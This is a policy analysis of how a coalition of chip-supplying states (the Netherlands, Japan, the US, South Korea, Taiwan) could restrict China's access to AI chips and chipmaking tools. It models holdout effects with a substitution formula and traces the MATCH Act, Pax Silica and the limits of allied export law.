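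Cloud capacity is a poor chokepoint because a state that can obtain chips can build its own data centres. It is more useful for monitoring, through what Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect. A cloud company can see how much computing each account uses and may notice a large training run, even if it does not know who ultimately owns the customer.

### How much a holdout matters

If a coalition stops selling one input and a holdout continues, the effect depends on the coalition's share of the supply and on how well the holdout's product can replace the members' products. Economists measure this substitutability by the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is higher when buyers can switch more easily. If σ is 3, a 1% rise in one supplier's price relative to another's reduces purchases from that supplier, relative to the other, by about 3%.

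A standard index of the buyer's cost is

P = (Σ aₖ pₖ^(1−σ))^(1/(1−σ)),

where pₖ is supplier k's price and aₖ is a weight for how useful the buyer finds its product. Each supplier's term in the sum, divided by the total, equals its share of the buyer's spending. When a coalition with a combined share s stops selling, its terms disappear and the sum shrinks to (1−s) times its former size. As long as σ is above 1 and the remaining prices do not change, the cost index rises by the factor

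(1−s)^(−1/(σ−1)).

*A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) uses this expression in its measure of one country's power over another. The expression gives how much more the buyer must spend to get something equally useful from the remaining suppliers. This amount can rise even if those suppliers keep their prices the same, because their products may suit the buyer less well.

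| Coalition's share of supply (s) | Cost factor if σ = 3 | Cost factor if σ = 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| 80% | 2.2 | 1.4 |
| 90% | 3.2 | 1.6 |
| 95% | 4.5 | 1.8 |
| 99% | 10 | 2.5 |

The last few per cent matter most because the buyer's cost depends on how much supply remains outside the coalition. When the coalition's share grows from 50% to 59%, outside supply falls by less than a fifth, and with σ = 3 the cost factor rises from 1.4 to 1.6. When its share grows from 90% to 99%, outside supply falls by nine-tenths and the cost factor rises from 3.2 to 10. At 100% the formula gives no finite cost, because the buyer can't get the input at any price.

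High-bandwidth memory is a rough example. If the United States alone stopped Micron's sales, s would be about 0.215, and with σ = 3 the buyer's cost would rise by only 13%. If South Korea alone stopped its two firms' sales, the cost would roughly double. If both acted, the buyer would lose all three suppliers. Micron's fifth of the market therefore matters much more once South Korea has joined. For the same reason, the last state to join a coalition can demand a lot in return for its cooperation.

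The value of 3 for σ is only an illustration. Clayton and colleagues use 6 for goods in general and 1.78 for financial services, where buyers find it much harder to switch. With a σ of 1.78, controlling 90% of supply would raise the cost about nineteenfold. Lithography machines are probably harder to substitute than the average traded good, so 6 is likely too high for them, at least in the first few years of a ban.

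### Why the coalition weakens with time

A factory that loses a supplier this month has to use whatever it can find. Given a few years, its engineers can redesign the product, adapt to another machine and train staff to use it. Substitution becomes easier, so σ rises. If σ rises from 3 to 6 while the coalition still controls 90% of supply, the cost factor falls from 3.2 to 1.6.

Outside suppliers also grow when they take over the coalition's customers. If the coalition's share meanwhile drops to 80%, the factor falls to 1.4, so a ban that initially more than tripled the buyer's cost would raise it by only about 40%.

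Domestic production has a similar effect. In their full formula, Clayton and colleagues also let buyers switch to domestic inputs, but assume that these replace foreign inputs less easily than foreign inputs replace one another. With their parameter values for goods, a coalition holding 90% of foreign supply raises the cost by about 58% for a buyer that imports everything, and by about 35% for one that already gets a quarter of its supply at home.

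Chinese toolmakers account for more than a quarter of chipmaking equipment sales in China, according to an estimate in Hindustan Times. However, that figure combines many kinds of machine, and a locally made etching tool cannot replace a lithography machine.

### What the formula leaves out

The formula assumes that holdouts can sell as much as the buyer wants at their old prices, but chipmakers often cannot expand quickly. If a holdout that makes a tenth of the world's memory chips has already sold its output, a cut-off buyer must outbid existing customers or wait for a new factory. In such cases the formula understates the coalition's strength, especially when the restricted state is large.

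Clayton and colleagues also argue, in *Understanding Geoeconomics in a Volatile World* (2026), that a medium-sized economy can resist much foreign pressure if an alternative supplier has just 10% of the market. A supplier of that size may have the capacity to meet all of a medium-sized country's demand but would probably struggle to meet China's. A small holdout could therefore undermine a coalition's restrictions on many smaller countries while helping China much less, at least until the holdout builds more capacity.

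The formula also treats every remaining product as a partial substitute, but some tasks have a minimum standard. If a chip needs memory of a certain speed and the holdout's memory is too slow, buying more of it does not help. The coalition may then have complete control of the advanced product, even if it controls only 90% of the wider market.

Defining the market too narrowly produces the opposite error. Since ASML makes every EUV machine, the formula implies an unlimited cost for a country that cannot buy one. China's cost has been large but finite because it could use DUV machines instead. Before calculating s, analysts have to decide which older or weaker products belong in the market, and the estimated cost can depend more on this choice than on σ.

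Even a large rise in an input's price may add little to the cost of the final product. If memory makes up 10% of a system's cost and the buyer cannot use less of it, raising the price of memory to 3.2 times its original level adds about 22% to the total. Akimitsu makes a similar point about gallium, a metal used in some chips. Gallium is a negligible share of a chip's cost, so even a steep price increase would barely raise that cost, but a factory that cannot get any gallium cannot make the chip.

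The formula also ignores the restricted state's ability to retaliate, as China has done with gallium. China produces about 99% of the world's primary gallium and does 90% of rare-earth processing. In 2023 it began requiring export licences for gallium and germanium, and in 2024 it stopped sales of both to American buyers. Akimitsu finds that such concentration is mainly in refining rather than in mineral deposits, so coalition members could build their own refineries. Until they do, the same calculation applies with China as the supplier and coalition members as the restricted states.

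### Coercion and denial

Clayton and colleagues study coercion, in which a powerful country threatens to withhold inputs unless others do what it asks. They measure its power by how much the target would lose without those inputs. This loss sets an upper limit on what the powerful country can demand, because the target would do better to refuse a larger demand.

Clayton and colleagues use 2019 data to estimate the power of a broad American coalition that includes the euro area, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. For many countries, the coalition controls more than 80% or 90% of imported financial services, and finance accounts for a large part of its power. That power would increase considerably if Singapore joined, because few suppliers would remain outside the coalition. The same reasoning applies to chip inputs, but the estimates are too coarse to carry over. Clayton and colleagues acknowledge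 that their broad categories of goods can hide a country's near-monopoly of one machine or mineral.

A country that coerces a target by threatening to stop supplies keeps its leverage if the target gives in and goes on buying. Once a coalition has denied supplies, its only remaining leverage is the offer to resume them, and the target has a strong reason to find substitutes. Clayton and colleagues analysed companies' earnings calls and analysts' reports and found that Chinese firms had responded to American chip controls by doing more research at home.

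They conclude that a powerful country can gain by credibly promising to limit its demands, because other countries then have less reason to build alternatives. This supports conditional access more than denial. If an AI coalition published attainable conditions for buying chips, importers would have a reason to keep depending on it. A coalition determined to deny a rival advanced chips under any conditions cannot make that rival the same promise.

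Clayton and colleagues also leave to later research how long alternatives take to build and how σ changes, both of which are central for chips. Their formula helps compare possible coalitions, but it cannot predict how long a ban would hold.

### The smallest coalition that would work

A coalition can succeed by controlling a single essential input, provided it controls all the good sources of that input. One input is enough because others cannot replace it. A factory without lithography, for example, cannot make up for it with extra memory. The coalition must control all the good sources because a buyer needs only one of them.

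| Input | Smallest set of states | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| EUV tools | Netherlands | DUV can partly substitute |
| Immersion DUV tools | Netherlands and Japan | Hundreds of machines already in China |
| Servicing and parts | Netherlands, Japan and the United States | Local engineers and copied parts |
| Design software | United States, with Germany's consent desirable | Existing copies and smaller suppliers |
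| Leading-edge fabrication | Taiwan, South Korea and the United States | Advanced chips made on older tools |
| High-bandwidth memory | South Korea and the United States | Stockpiles and new suppliers |
| Finished AI chips | United States for the leading designs | Resale and Chinese designs |
| Cloud capacity | No small set | Data centres in many countries |

In principle, the Netherlands and Japan could stop a country that has no immersion DUV or EUV machines from building an advanced chip industry by withholding both. China has already stockpiled DUV machines, so a coalition restricting China must also control servicing and the other tools in the factory. It needs the United States for this. SemiAnalysis' *The gaps in the new China lithography* reports that American firms held most of the market for machines that deposit, etch and inspect layers on a wafer. It names ASM International of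 the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron of Japan as competitors that could take their sales, so the Dutch and Japanese governments matter for more than lithography.

Keeping a country from buying finished AI chips requires a different group of states. The United States has authority over Nvidia and most other leading designers, but a restricted firm could design its own chip and order it from a foreign factory. Taiwan and South Korea would have to refuse those orders, and South Korea is also indispensable for memory. A coalition trying to block both domestic production and imports would need all five states, which Belfield names as the essential suppliers for his Secure Chips Agreement.

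Germany is a plausible sixth member because the German firm Zeiss makes the optics for ASML's machines. In principle, the German government could hold up new machines if the Dutch government changed its mind and wanted to sell them. *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority* (Allen and Goldston, 2025) covers the export control laws of Germany as well as those of the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan.

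They also treat controls on services separately from controls on listed goods. A government may have the power to stop a machine at the border but no clear power to stop an engineer from repairing one abroad. The power over repairs matters more for the 340 or more DUV machines already in China, so a coalition would need to check that prospective members have it before treating servicing as a chokepoint.

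## Getting supplier states to agree

The Netherlands and Japan make the lithography machines that a coalition would most need to withhold from China, and their companies earn billions of dollars by selling and repairing machines there. A supplier state will join only if it expects to be better off inside the coalition than outside it, that is, if

S + C + P > L + R,

where S is the extra security it gains by taking part, C is any compensation, P is the penalties it avoids, L is the sales its firms lose, and R is the cost of the retaliation it expects. All five are forecasts, and a government may weigh them differently from its largest exporter.

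S includes only the security that the state's own participation adds. Suppose two states, A and B, make comparable machines. Each gains 5 units of security if both stop selling to a rival, but only 1 unit if only one does, because the rival can then buy most of what it needs from the other state. A state that stops selling loses 3 units of sales, which go to the other state if it keeps selling.

| | B restricts | B sells |
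|---|---|---|
| A restricts | A gets 2, B gets 2 | A gets −2, B gets 4 |
| A sells | A gets 4, B gets −2 | Both get 0 |

A is 2 units better off selling, whatever B does. B faces the same choice, so both sell and get 0, although both would prefer to restrict together. Compensation or a penalty worth more than 2 units would make restricting the better choice for each state, and the amount would have to be larger if the states expected retaliation. A binding promise by each state to restrict only if the other does could work without any payment, because the choice would then be between 2 units each and 0. Each state would still be tempted to grant lenient licences afterwards.

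A state that plans to join eventually can profit by letting others go first, because it makes extra sales in the meantime and its customers stock up before the ban. According to Hindustan Times, Chinese firms accounted for about 15% of ASML's equipment sales in 2022 and 40% in 2024, and the number of DUV machines in Chinese factories has more than doubled since the end of 2023. A state may still move first if it cares enough about the restriction, which in the example means gaining more than 3 units of security from acting alone.

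### The American rules and the allied response

The United States acted first, in October 2022. Its new rules required licences for tools going to Chinese factories that made advanced chips, and stopped American companies and citizens from supporting those factories without permission. The main American toolmakers, Applied Materials, KLA and Lam Research, could no longer service machines there, but ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron still could.

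The US government had already persuaded the Dutch to stop one important sale. During President Trump's first term, ASML was due to ship an EUV machine to a Chinese customer, and US law could not block the sale because the machine contained too little American content. Amuse on X's *Strip the MATCH Act From the Defense Bill*, an opinion piece in a pro-Trump newsletter, recounts that Secretary of State Mike Pompeo raised the sale with Prime Minister Mark Rutte. The Dutch government saw an American intelligence assessment and let the export licence lapse.

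In January 2023 the United States, Japan and the Netherlands reached an understanding on chipmaking tools, but they never published its terms, so outsiders cannot tell whether a later dispute involves a broken promise. Japan and the Netherlands each acted through their own national rules. Japan began requiring licences for 23 types of equipment in July 2023, and the Netherlands began requiring them for ASML's more advanced immersion DUV machines that September. Neither government named China as the target.

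The Dutch rule left out two older immersion machines, the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i. In October 2023 the United States claimed authority over sales of these machines to certain Chinese factories by lowering to zero the minimum share of American content that brings such a machine under US law. In September 2024 the Dutch government extended its own licensing to both models, and ASML told shareholders it would now apply for these licences in The Hague instead of Washington.

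Once Washington can block a sale, an ally may lose that sale whether or not it joins, so it gives up less by joining. By licensing the two machines itself, the Dutch government probably gave up few additional sales and regained the power to decide.

The Foreign Direct Product Rule (FDPR) can apply even to a machine with no American parts. The United States used the rule against Huawei in 2020 to stop foreign factories using American tools from making the company's chips. In December 2024 it extended the rule to chipmaking equipment but exempted the Netherlands, Japan and other countries. So far, the United States has mainly threatened to use the rule against ASML and Tokyo Electron rather than applying it to them.

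### What the allied rules still allow

The main remaining gap is the servicing of existing tools. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* explains that the Netherlands and Japan let their firms service tools in Chinese factories even if they would no longer allow the sale of those tools.

American rules also bar sales to particular factories, while the allied rules mostly cover particular types of machine. A factory that cannot buy an American tool may therefore still get a similar one from Japan. The Dutch government also still allows some immersion DUV sales by granting licences for them.

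Amuse on X cites a congressional investigation which found that five leading American, Dutch and Japanese toolmakers increased their sales to Chinese state-owned companies from $9.5 billion in 2022 to $26.2 billion in 2024, while controls were tightening. The total includes sales by American firms, so we cannot tell from it how much business Dutch and Japanese firms took from them.

Ending servicing would cost the Dutch revenue, and it is unclear how much security the allies would gain. Some experts cited by ChinaTalk think the affected tools would stop working within a year, but ChinaTalk itself expects the local engineers to keep maintaining them and sees parts as the bigger problem. DUV machines need replacement lasers, which usually come from ASML's subsidiary Cymer or the Japanese firm Gigaphoton, though a Beijing company, RSLaser, might supply some.

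### The MATCH Act and its versions

Members of Congress wrote the MATCH Act to end this waiting. Its Senate sponsors say in Senate Democrats' *Leader Schumer And Senators Kim, Ricketts, Risch Introduce MATCH Act* that it would keep critical tools from adversaries and level the playing field for American firms. The second aim gives allies some reason to suspect that commercial rivalry is behind the security argument.

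The bill has changed considerably since the spring. The table compares a draft of the original House bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026), with the U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026) and the substitute text offered to the House Foreign Affairs Committee in April.

| | House draft, 27 March | Senate bill, 13 April | House substitute, 20 April |
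|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for allies | 150 days, plus up to 90 | 150 days, plus up to 90 | 240 days, plus up to 60 |
| Equipment named | All immersion DUV machines, cryogenic etching tools, cobalt deposition tools, and tools for the vertical connections in stacked chips | The same types | Equipment in specified US control categories, including immersion DUV |
| Chinese firms singled out | Five chipmakers and technology firms, ten toolmakers | CXMT, Hua Hong, Huawei, SMIC, YMTC | CXMT, SMIC and YMTC, through an earlier law |
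| Sales licences | Policy of denial | Policy of denial | Presumption of denial |
| Servicing licences | Policy of denial | Policy of denial | Licence required |
| Expiry | After five years | None | After five years |

SMIC is China's largest contract chipmaker, and CXMT and YMTC make memory chips. All three versions would also restrict sales to Chinese toolmakers and to other Chinese-owned factories that make advanced chips. They exempt existing factories in China owned by foreign companies. The exemption protects South Korean memory makers, which have large plants there, giving Seoul one less reason to object.

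The Senate bill defines a chokepoint more precisely than the House texts do. A tool stays on the list unless restricted countries can make enough of it to meet 75% of their own current demand, at a quality that chipmakers elsewhere would accept as readily as the market leader's. Officials could measure production against demand fairly easily, but to judge quality they would have to guess what those chipmakers would choose.

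The U.S. House of Representatives substitute would give American agencies 90 days to list the tools and factories that need controls. The agencies would ask allied supplier countries to adopt matching rules and, after 240 days, report which had not. The Commerce Department would then have to control those countries' exports itself. Under the Senate bill, officials would first have to certify that they had exhausted diplomacy and that further delay would materially undermine national security. An administration that did not want to confront an ally could delay more easily under the Senate bill.

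All three versions of the fallback controls use the FDPR to cover foreign machines made with American technology, and they also cover machines with any American content. They extend to machines containing chips that were presumably designed or made with American technology, which could include almost any modern tool. The House substitute lets officials remove the exemptions that allied toolmakers now have. A company that defied the controls could face fines and lose access to American technology, according to ChinaTalk. The United States could lift its controls once an ally adopted equivalent ones, but would have to reimpose them within 60 days of finding that the ally had materially weakened its rules.

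The committee's substitute was a response to complaints from allies and industry. Reuters' *US Bill Targeting Chinese Chipmaking Scaled Back Under Pressure* (2026) reported that the substitute dropped the countrywide ban on cryogenic etching tools, which Lam Research and Tokyo Electron make, but kept the ban on immersion DUV machines. It also reported that servicing applications would no longer face a policy of denial. The substitute's text is less clear on this point, because it first requires only a licence for servicing, but a later clause requires officials to certify that they judge servicing applications by "the same standard" as sales, which is a presumption of denial.

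### Whether the bill is in the defence act

The committee advanced the bill on 22 April (by 36 votes to 8, according to Amuse on X). Its chairman, Brian Mast, argued in the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances MATCH Act* (2026) that China could not make its own chips without these tools and probably would not be able to for years. Supporters then tried to attach the bill to the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2027, the annual defence policy law that Congress almost always passes. Amendment 6585, the version proposed for the Senate's defence bill, kept the 150-day deadline and covered all immersion DUV machines.

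By early December 2026, House and Senate leaders had agreed to attach the MATCH Act to the final defence package. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval they needed, gave it on 3 December. Congress had not yet released the package or voted on it. Eastland's sources said that companies would be able to seek permission to service restricted tools, which earlier provisions would have banned outright.

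The deadline in the final package was still uncertain. Hindustan Times reported that allies would have eight months, which could mean either the House's 240 days or the Senate's 150 days with the full extension. Either period would give Chinese factories time to order machines and parts. To limit such stockpiling, the bill made any extension conditional on a report of what officials had done to prevent it, but a toolmaker could still legally fill orders during the initial period.

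### ASML's losses and the governments' positions

ASML's dependence on China has fallen since the buying rush of 2024. *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China's Access To Chipmaking Tools* (Zhang, 2026) reports that China accounted for 29.1% of the company's net sales in 2025 and that ASML expected about 20% in 2026. IO+ estimates that the MATCH Act puts up to $9 billion in sales at risk. *美國會推 MATCH Act 擴大晶片設備禁令 歐盟艾司摩爾首當其衝* (葉, 2026) cites a JPMorgan estimate that the proposed controls could cut ASML's 2028 revenue by 10%. That is about half the share of sales ASML expected from China in 2026, so the bank may expect ASML to keep some of its Chinese business or find other buyers.

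Servicing brings in recurring income and helps keep customers. ChinaTalk says allied firms earn up to 25% of their income from servicing tools in China. This cannot be right for ASML in 2026, since the company expects sales and servicing in China together to bring in only about 20%. The figure might fit a toolmaker that depends more on China. Hindustan Times reports that Applied Materials and Tokyo Electron each get a larger share of their revenue there than ASML does.

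ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, argues that the restrictions would speed up China's development of competing machines. He has an interest in saying so, but Chinese toolmakers' share of their home market has grown from under a tenth in 2021 to over a quarter now. Sales to China also help pay for the research that keeps ASML and Tokyo Electron ahead of these firms. A ban could therefore cost the Netherlands more in the long run than the initial loss of sales.

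The Dutch government accepts the ban on EUV machines but wants ASML to keep selling less advanced ones. *荷蘭宣布加入美國「矽和平宣言」 確保AI供應鏈安全* reports that the government fears losing those sales to Japanese manufacturers. This is the problem in the two-state example, and it gives the Dutch a reason to want any new limits to bind Japan equally. The MATCH Act would bind both countries, but the Dutch government still objects, partly on grounds of sovereignty, since it regards the bill as an unacceptable extension of American law.

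Dutch ministers have opposed the bill openly. On a visit to Beijing on 25 November, Foreign Minister Tom Berendsen said his government was focused on making sure Congress did not pass it. Prime Minister Rob Jetten planned to raise the bill with Trump at the G20 summit in mid-December. The trade minister said that if it became law, the Netherlands would ask the administration not to enforce it.

The main evidence of Japan's position is its rules and its companies' interests. Japan restricts advanced equipment but lets Tokyo Electron service machines in Chinese factories that American firms cannot enter. The bill would put Tokyo Electron, Nikon and Canon under the same pressure as ASML. Nikon also sells immersion DUV machines, so it could gain if the United States restricted only ASML, but the bill would prevent that.

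The European Union supports the Dutch. Maroš Šefčovič, its trade commissioner, says allies should agree on export controls through consultation, not impose them on one another. When the EU objected to the bill, the White House replied that Congress was behind it, according to a senior European official quoted by 葉. China's embassy in Washington said China opposes American efforts to coerce other countries into a technological blockade and would protect its rights and interests. This implies a risk of retaliation against the Dutch and the Japanese, though China did not say what it would do.

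### A deadline or a free hand for negotiators

Amuse on X argues that the MATCH Act would weaken Trump in negotiations with the Dutch. Jetten might, for example, offer to have ASML immediately stop servicing its most capable machines at several advanced Chinese factories, and to share intelligence about their users, if the Dutch could keep selling to a set of older factories. Such a deal could slow China's chipmakers sooner than a wider ban would, but Trump might be unable to accept it, because the House substitute forbids officials to use the waiver to approve allied rules that have less practical effect than American ones.

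The record since 2022 gives supporters of a deadline a strong answer, because the administration was already free to make such a deal and the servicing gap remained. Allies have good reason to keep selling when they see no date for action, and ChinaTalk notes that the United States had not substantially updated its chip controls since December 2024.

The deadline is useful only if allies expect Washington to act on it. The expected penalty for staying out is roughly its size multiplied by the chance that officials impose it. ChinaTalk expects the administration to enforce no more than the minimum, and the Dutch government's plan to request non-enforcement suggests that it also sees some chance of weak enforcement. A mandatory law makes it harder for an American president to back down, but it cannot ensure that officials investigate every repair in a Chinese factory.

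American industry is also divided. Toolmakers have complained that foreign rivals face weaker rules, but in October three trade groups, including the chip-equipment association SEMI, urged Senate leaders to reconsider the export-control amendments to the defence bill. They warned that technical definitions in a statute would go out of date and that rigid rules would harm cooperation with allies. The House versions would expire after five years, which limits this problem, but five years covers several generations of AI chips.

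### Pax Silica

While Congress debated penalties, the State Department offered allies a reason to cooperate. Jacob Helberg, the under secretary for economic affairs, hosted the first Pax Silica summit on 12 December 2025. Seven countries signed its declaration: the United States, Australia, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and the United Kingdom. India and the United Arab Emirates joined later. The Netherlands signed on 23 June 2026 and was the fifteenth signatory by the State Department's count, according to ANP's *Nederland sluit zich aan bij Amerikaanse AI-alliantie*.

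Reports differ on which other members have joined Pax Silica. Computable's *Nederland sluit zich aan bij Pax Silica* (2026) names Taiwan as a participant and says the European Commission intended to join soon. Evertiq's *EU ansluter sig till Pax Silica för AI och halvledare* (2026), citing the Financial Times, says the EU, Germany and Greece had already joined. If Germany and Taiwan both take part, the group includes all the states that supply the most important chipmaking inputs, along with several that mainly offer minerals, money or markets.

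Members agree to cooperate on the chip and AI supply chain, from raw materials to finished hardware, and to depend less on China. They also aim to develop common standards. These goals are much broader than export control. In November 2026 members added their accord on theft and illicit transfer, which is closer to what a restrictive coalition does.

Pax Silica has little control over its members' export policies. Governments join by signing a declaration, and the Netherlands kept its own licensing rules when it joined. *Netherlands joins US chip pact while fighting ASML export curbs* (Gore-Langton, 2026) reports that the Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, signed during a trip on which he was lobbying against the MATCH Act. A member that ignores the group's aims may lose goodwill and a share of joint projects, but these penalties are small compared with a large loss of sales.

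The Dutch had good reasons to sign while opposing the bill. Sjoerdsma expected membership to strengthen the country's trading position and suggested it could bring AI investment and high-tech jobs. IO+'s *Netherlands joins Pax Silica amid ASML export control row* (2026) adds that ASM International and PhotonDelta, a Dutch programme for light-based chips, could gain from closer work with American, Japanese and South Korean partners. ASML supported the decision. Membership also gave the Dutch a place to negotiate with Washington and a way to show they took collective security seriously, and they gave up no sales to China by joining.

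When the Dutch joined Pax Silica, the timing also helped their case in Washington. A week earlier, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had told ASML that American officials feared one of its top machines had reached China. The company replied that it had never shipped an EUV machine there. Joining let the Dutch present their opposition to the MATCH Act as a disagreement about method between allies with the same aim.

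### What each approach has achieved

Persuasion has the best record of stopping new sales. It stopped the EUV shipment before the United States had clear legal power to block it, and the understanding of January 2023 led two governments to adopt their own controls. American officials had intelligence to offer, and the allies had some of the same worries about China. But the allies also knew that the United States might extend its own rules if talks failed, so it is hard to say how much persuasion would have achieved alone.

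Offering economic benefits has recruited members faster. Pax Silica brought the United States fourteen partners in just over six months, but the Dutch case suggests that broad economic benefits do not secure a particular export ban. A country receives the benefits for signing, whether or not it later stops a sale. American officials could change this by requiring countries to align their export controls before they can join some projects, but they would risk driving away members that joined for investment.

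The US government has barely tried direct compensation. Both the original House draft and the Senate bill would require officials to assess incentives for allies, but neither provides money for them. The Senate text describes an agreement reached partly through "positive incentives" as the most sustainable route. Replacing ASML's lost sales could cost billions of dollars a year, and American toolmakers that lost business in 2022 without receiving help would object to aid for a foreign rival. Guaranteed orders from new factories in allied countries might be easier to defend, because the buyers would get machines in return.

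Compulsion closed a specific gap when the Dutch took over licensing of the two older DUV machines. The servicing gap is harder to close this way, because more revenue is at stake and officials cannot stop the work at a border. The threat of the MATCH Act has so far produced more lobbying than new allied controls. It also gives ASML and Tokyo Electron a reason to reduce their use of American parts and technology, which would slowly weaken the legal basis for the threat. They could not do so quickly, because ASML's light sources come from Cymer in California.

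These approaches would probably work better together than any has alone. A common starting date for Dutch and Japanese controls would ease each country's fear of losing customers to the other, and orders or investment could make up for some of the sales both would lose. The threat of American controls would then matter mainly for a government that still preferred to wait. An agreement would have to explicitly cover repairs and spare parts, which the allies' rules since 2023 have largely left to each government.

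## Writing the common rules and enforcing them

Once governments agree to restrict the same machines, officials have to write rules that licensing officers and customs inspectors can apply. The January 2023 understanding left large gaps in these rules, over repairs and other matters. Kevin Wolf, who had run export administration at the US Commerce Department, told the Senate a month later that Japan and the Netherlands would not list Chinese companies by name or control supplies to Chinese toolmakers. American firms faced both restrictions. Allen and Goldston, who quote his testimony, argue that weak legal powers cannot fully explain why the allies did less.

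### Treaty or understanding, consensus or majority

A treaty would bind later governments, and ministers could cite it when exporters complain. But it would need approval from several parliaments, probably after a long public argument in which the restricted state could threaten each of them in turn. An informal understanding is much faster. The 2023 understanding led to new Japanese and Dutch rules within eight months, but its terms remain unpublished. Members could instead publish a short statement of their duties and put the technical limits in an annex that officials can amend.

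COCOM let any member block a decision. Majority voting would prevent that, but each government issues its own export licences, so one that lost a vote on its main export could refuse to change its law. Requiring consent only from the states that make the item may be enough. For immersion DUV machines, those are the Netherlands and Japan. Other members would promise not to resell the machines, but they might resent having no vote, since China could retaliate against them too.

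### Items, companies or countries

Controls on listed items are the easiest to apply at a border, because an inspector can compare a machine with a specification. But firms can design products that fall just below the specification. After October 2022, Nvidia sold Chinese customers slightly weaker chips that the Commerce Department later judged "nearly comparable" for training AI models.

Controls on named companies spare harmless buyers but are easy to evade through unlisted companies. The US Entity List names about 3,400 parties, roughly 1,100 of them Chinese. In September 2025 the Commerce Department extended its restrictions to any subsidiary at least half owned by a listed company. A trade lawyer quoted in Reuters' *US expands export blacklist to include Chinese subsidiaries* expected owners to restructure and said "the game of whack-a-mole will continue". The Bureau of Industry and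 Security (2025) soon suspended this rule until 9 November 2026 and may prolong the suspension.

Under a countrywide control, officials don't have to tell one Chinese buyer from another. For years the United States blocked chip sales to customers openly tied to the Chinese military but allowed sales to commercial firms, and shell companies passed the chips on to the blocked customers. The October 2022 rules covered all of China for this reason. A countrywide control also burdens every civilian buyer in China and forces allies to name China even if they prefer not to. A coalition can probably rely on an item list for lithography machines, which are large and few, but chips need a country rule as well.

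### Repairs, re-exports and refusals

Servicing needs its own clause because a visiting engineer might not carry any listed goods. The United States covered such work in October 2022 by reinterpreting an existing law that restricted Americans from supporting foreign weapons of mass destruction. The Bureau decided that helping China make advanced chips "could involve" such support. Allied laws on services are also limited to these weapons, but no ally reads them so broadly. To cover servicing, allies would have to adopt the American reading, which their courts might find strained, or pass new laws.

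Spare parts are hard to define in a rule. A rule that lists parts by specification may catch lasers and valves with many ordinary uses, while a rule that covers any part meant for a restricted machine depends on the exporter knowing where the part will go. Members also have to control exports of each other's parts. Chinese firms used to get American components without a licence through foreign partners, and Washington widened the FDPR partly to stop this.

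In 2019, Japan began requiring individual licences to sell South Korea certain chemicals for chipmaking. Japanese firms responded by moving production to their South Korean subsidiaries, according to a World Bank analysis cited by Allen and Goldston. This was legal because Japan had no rule on foreign production. A coalition could close this gap if each member licensed its own companies' foreign plants, which would offend allies less than if Washington did it.

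Members would also want to tell each other which exports they have refused, as nuclear suppliers do to stop one member undercutting another. A refused chip buyer can return under a new name, so a useful notice would identify the owners and the intended data centre as well as the company. Firms may fear that rivals will learn who their customers are, so governments could limit the notices to licensing agencies.

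### Start dates, reviews and expiry

The Dutch and Japanese governments announced their 2023 controls several months before they took effect. China imported $5 billion of chipmaking equipment in June and July that year, mostly from the Netherlands and Japan, up from $2.9 billion in the same months of 2022. If countries started their controls on the same date, very soon after announcing them, Chinese buyers would have less time to import equipment beforehand.

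Rules for chips also need frequent revision. The United States changed its definition of advanced chip production in December 2024 and again in January 2025. An expiry date makes governments justify a control again, which protects exporters from rules that no longer serve their purpose. But if renewal requires consensus, one member can end the control by withholding its consent, while without an expiry date, one strict member can keep an obsolete control in force. Casey notes that the US Export Control Reform Act of 2018, unlike its predecessors, has no expiry date. A coalition could set a date for review and let the control continue unless most of the supplier states vote to end it.

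### Why the Wassenaar Arrangement cannot do this work

The Wassenaar Arrangement, COCOM's successor, can add an item to its common lists only if every member consents. Russia is a member, so it can veto a new control on chipmaking tools. Members can usually add items only once a year, and an addition can take up to three years even when nobody objects.

Wassenaar's founding document also says the arrangement "will not be directed against any state or group of states". A list aimed at China would contradict this. Even if Russia agreed to list a machine, any member could license its sale to a Chinese factory.

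Some members now work around Russia by adopting the same new entries in their national laws, an approach known as "Wassenaar minus one". In September 2024, the United States introduced new controls on quantum computers, certain chipmaking tools and other advanced technology, and exempted many exports of these items to countries with equivalent controls. The exemption gives other countries a reason to match the US list, and neither side has to sign a treaty or name a target.

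The exemptions from the FDPR for Dutch and Japanese equipment are a similar reward. South Korea received none in December 2024, so American rules covered its chipmaking equipment and high-bandwidth memory, though it could be exempted if it adopted equivalent controls. This method is quick, but Washington alone decides what counts as equivalent. Countries can also control the same items but license them differently. The United States usually presumes it will refuse sales of controlled chips to China, whereas Japan was reported in 2023 to have chosen a more lenient standard for its equipment.

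### What allied law permits

Allen and Goldston surveyed the allies' export control laws in early 2025. All the allies could control chips and chipmaking tools that no international regime lists, but they had weaker powers over named companies and services.

| | Items outside international lists | Named companies | Services such as repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU and the Netherlands | Member states may control them for public security or human rights | No list; governments must use sanctions law | Weapons of mass destruction only |
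| Japan | Yes, under a 1949 trade law | Only those linked to weapons of mass destruction or certain military uses | Weapons of mass destruction only |
| South Korea | Yes | Yes, with narrower powers than the US | Weapons of mass destruction only, but a separate law protects industrial technology |
| Taiwan | Yes, with some rules covering all of China | Yes, with narrower powers than the US | Weapons of mass destruction only, but other rules restrict work for China's chip industry |

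The EU cannot require its members to control chip technology, so the Dutch and German governments must each act on their own. The Dutch used the public security power for their 2023 rule on lithography machines. South Korea has often used its technology law to stop firms transferring know-how to China, but that law protects Korean competitiveness and does not necessarily serve the coalition's aims. In June 2025, Taiwan used its power over named companies to add Huawei and SMIC to its list.

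These differences make an item list the easiest common rule to adopt. An agreement on servicing would take longer, because several members would first have to change their laws or find another legal basis.

### Resale, front companies and recent prosecutions

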